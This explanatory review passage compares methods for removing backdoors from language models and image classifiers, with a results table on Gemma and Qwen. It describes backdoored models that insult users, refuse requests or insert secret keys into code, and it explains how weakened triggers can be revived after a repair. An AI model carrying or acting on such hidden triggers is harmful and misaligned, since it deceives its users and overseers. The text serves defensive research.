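People who propose a repair usually choose the attacks they test it on, so independent comparisons are valuable. In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) tested several repair methods on two models with about four billion weights each. The backdoors made the models insult the user, refuse a request or insert a secret key into code, and each backdoor came with two kinds of trigger.

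Clean fine-tuning, CROW and BD-VAX don't need the trigger. CROW trains the model to keep its internal activity similar from one layer to the next. BD-VAX makes backdoored copies of the model to find which parts tend to change, suppresses those parts and fine-tunes the rest. The other two methods use the trigger. OSFT fine-tunes the model on ordinary answers to triggered prompts, and NEEDLE, the researchers' own method, edits the weights to cancel the trigger's effect on the model's internal activity.

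| Repair | Needs the trigger | Gemma: attack success | Gemma: change in ability | Qwen: attack success | Qwen: change in ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.5% | – | 99.1% | – |
| Clean fine-tuning | No | 69.3% | +0.8% | 65.4% | +2.0% |
| CROW | No | 5.0% | −14.8% | 63.3% | −4.5% |
| BD-VAX | No | 37.6% | +1.6% | 27.8% | +3.9% |
| OSFT | Yes | 29.4% | +0.7% | 29.6% | +1.9% |
| NEEDLE | Yes | 1.7% | −0.5% | 5.0% | −0.7% |

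No method that works without the trigger did well on both models. CROW nearly eliminated the backdoors in Gemma, but the repaired model lost almost 15% of its ability and gave harmful answers to about 20 more requests per hundred. It left most of Qwen's backdoors working. Results also varied widely between attacks. Clean fine-tuning left Gemma's backdoors at 69% on average with a standard deviation of 42 points, which is possible only if some nearly vanished and others hardly changed.

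Knowing the trigger wasn't always enough either. OSFT left the two code backdoors in Qwen working 85.5% and 90% of the time. It probably failed because it had trained the model to ignore the trigger in general requests, while these backdoors acted only when somebody asked for code.

Removing a backdoor can also make a model less safe. Kim and colleagues found that a backdoor's effect on a model's internal activity overlaps with the activity that makes the model refuse harmful requests. When they cancelled one Gemma backdoor without protecting refusals, the share of harmful requests the model answered rose by 14 percentage points, compared with about 6 points with the protection in NEEDLE.

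This comparison isn't fully independent. Kim and colleagues were promoting their own method, and CROW's and BD-VAX's designers had already tested them on two of the three behaviours. Kim and colleagues also didn't test Lethe or DeCNIP. But other comparisons also show methods doing well in one setting and badly in another. In the DeCNIP tests, CROW left backdoors working 44.6% of the time on average. In the Lethe tests on Llama-2, fine-pruning left backdoors working between 14% and 54% of the time in classification tasks, but no more than 7% in chatbot tasks. BEEAR, which resembles latent adversarial training, cut one Llama-2 backdoor's success rate to 3.7% but left another's at 83.4%.

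In *SoK*, the largest comparison of defences, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers and ran over 3,000 experiments on image classifiers, using 16 defences and five attacks. They found that a defence's effectiveness varied substantially with the dataset, the network and the rest of the set-up. Defences for language models have been tested less extensively. *BackdoorLLM* (2024), a widely used benchmark, tests defences only against poisoned training data, because few public defences exist for other attacks, such as direct changes to the weights.

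### Judging a repair without the trigger

Every success rate in these experiments was measured by people who knew the trigger. After the repair, they could add it to a few hundred inputs and count how often it worked. A recipient who does not know the trigger can measure how much clean accuracy the repair lost, but has no comparable way to measure how much it weakened the backdoor.

This makes it easy to misapply a good method without noticing. *TARE* (2026) gives an example with a repair called NAD, which trains the suspect model to imitate a fine-tuned copy of itself, known as the teacher. At first NAD removed the backdoor in none of 14 cases, because the researchers had fine-tuned the teacher too gently and it still had the backdoor. With a better teacher, NAD succeeded in 13 of the 14. The researchers could see the first failure because they had the trigger. A recipient using the same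 settings without the trigger would have had a model that looked fine but still contained the backdoor.

Even a low success rate with the right trigger doesn't prove that a backdoor is gone. Researchers often treat a backdoor as removed when it works less than 10% of the time. *DHBE* (2023) describes image classifiers that met this standard after fine-tuning, fine-pruning or NAD. In most cases, the attack succeeded often when the attacker put four copies of the trigger in the corners of the image instead of one copy.

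*Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) likewise warns that a repaired model may retain part of the backdoor. An attacker can then query the model repeatedly and adjust the trigger until it works again. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) tests such an attack on repaired classifiers of German road signs, allowing the attacker unlimited queries and access to the probability of every class. Against the paper's own repair method, the revived backdoor still worked at least half the time in half of the scenarios. A company can make this attack harder by limiting queries and returning only the final answer, but not if the attacker has a copy of the repaired weights.

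A recipient can get some indirect evidence of whether a repair worked. If a search such as Neural Cleanse or the Microsoft scanner has already recovered a working trigger, they can try it again after the repair, alone and in several copies. Otherwise, they could plant a few varied backdoors of their own before the repair and see whether those survive. If they do, the repair was probably too weak, but the attacker's backdoor may remain even if they don't, as backdoors triggered by fixed sentences did in the experiments by Bouger and colleagues. A repeated trigger search that finds nothing is also weak evidence, because the repair may only have made the model respond to fewer variations of its trigger, as adversarial training can.

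### Cleaning compared with starting again

A repair also lowers accuracy when the model has no backdoor. *TARE* measures this loss by applying the same repair to a twin of the backdoored model that was trained without poison. In results from BackdoorBench, a shared framework for testing attacks and defences on image classifiers, the repairs lowered the clean twins' accuracy by an average of 1.98 percentage points. Removing the backdoor added only about 0.36 points to the loss, and the true figure could be zero, so nearly all of the loss came from the repair itself. If backdoors are as rare as they seem, a company that repairs every model a scanner flags will mostly be reducing the accuracy of clean models.

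The loss in accuracy may also fall mainly on one kind of input, as it did on speed limit signs in the original BadNets. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) therefore argues for checking how well a repair preserves accuracy in each class.

Whether these drawbacks are acceptable depends on the alternative. In 2018 the alternative was to train a new network. Fine-pruning took Liu and colleagues a few minutes, while training AlexNet, a well-known image network, could take more than six days. Almost no one can train a large language model from scratch, so the drawbacks of almost any repair are small by comparison.

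But most users who distrust a model can replace it without training one from scratch, by taking a different pre-trained model from a publisher they trust and fine-tuning it on their own data. Lethe has similar requirements, since its user must already have a trusted base model and clean examples of the task. In the emotion test, Llama-2 models trained only on clean data scored 91.6% and 92.4%, while the backdoored models that Lethe had repaired scored between 82.4% and 93.0%. For a task like this, fine-tuning a trusted model gives about the same accuracy or better and uses none of the suspect weights.

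Repair makes more sense when the suspect model has an ability the user can't reproduce, for example because an outside firm trained it on data that nobody else has. The user must then either repair the model and accept a remaining risk they can't measure, or do without it.
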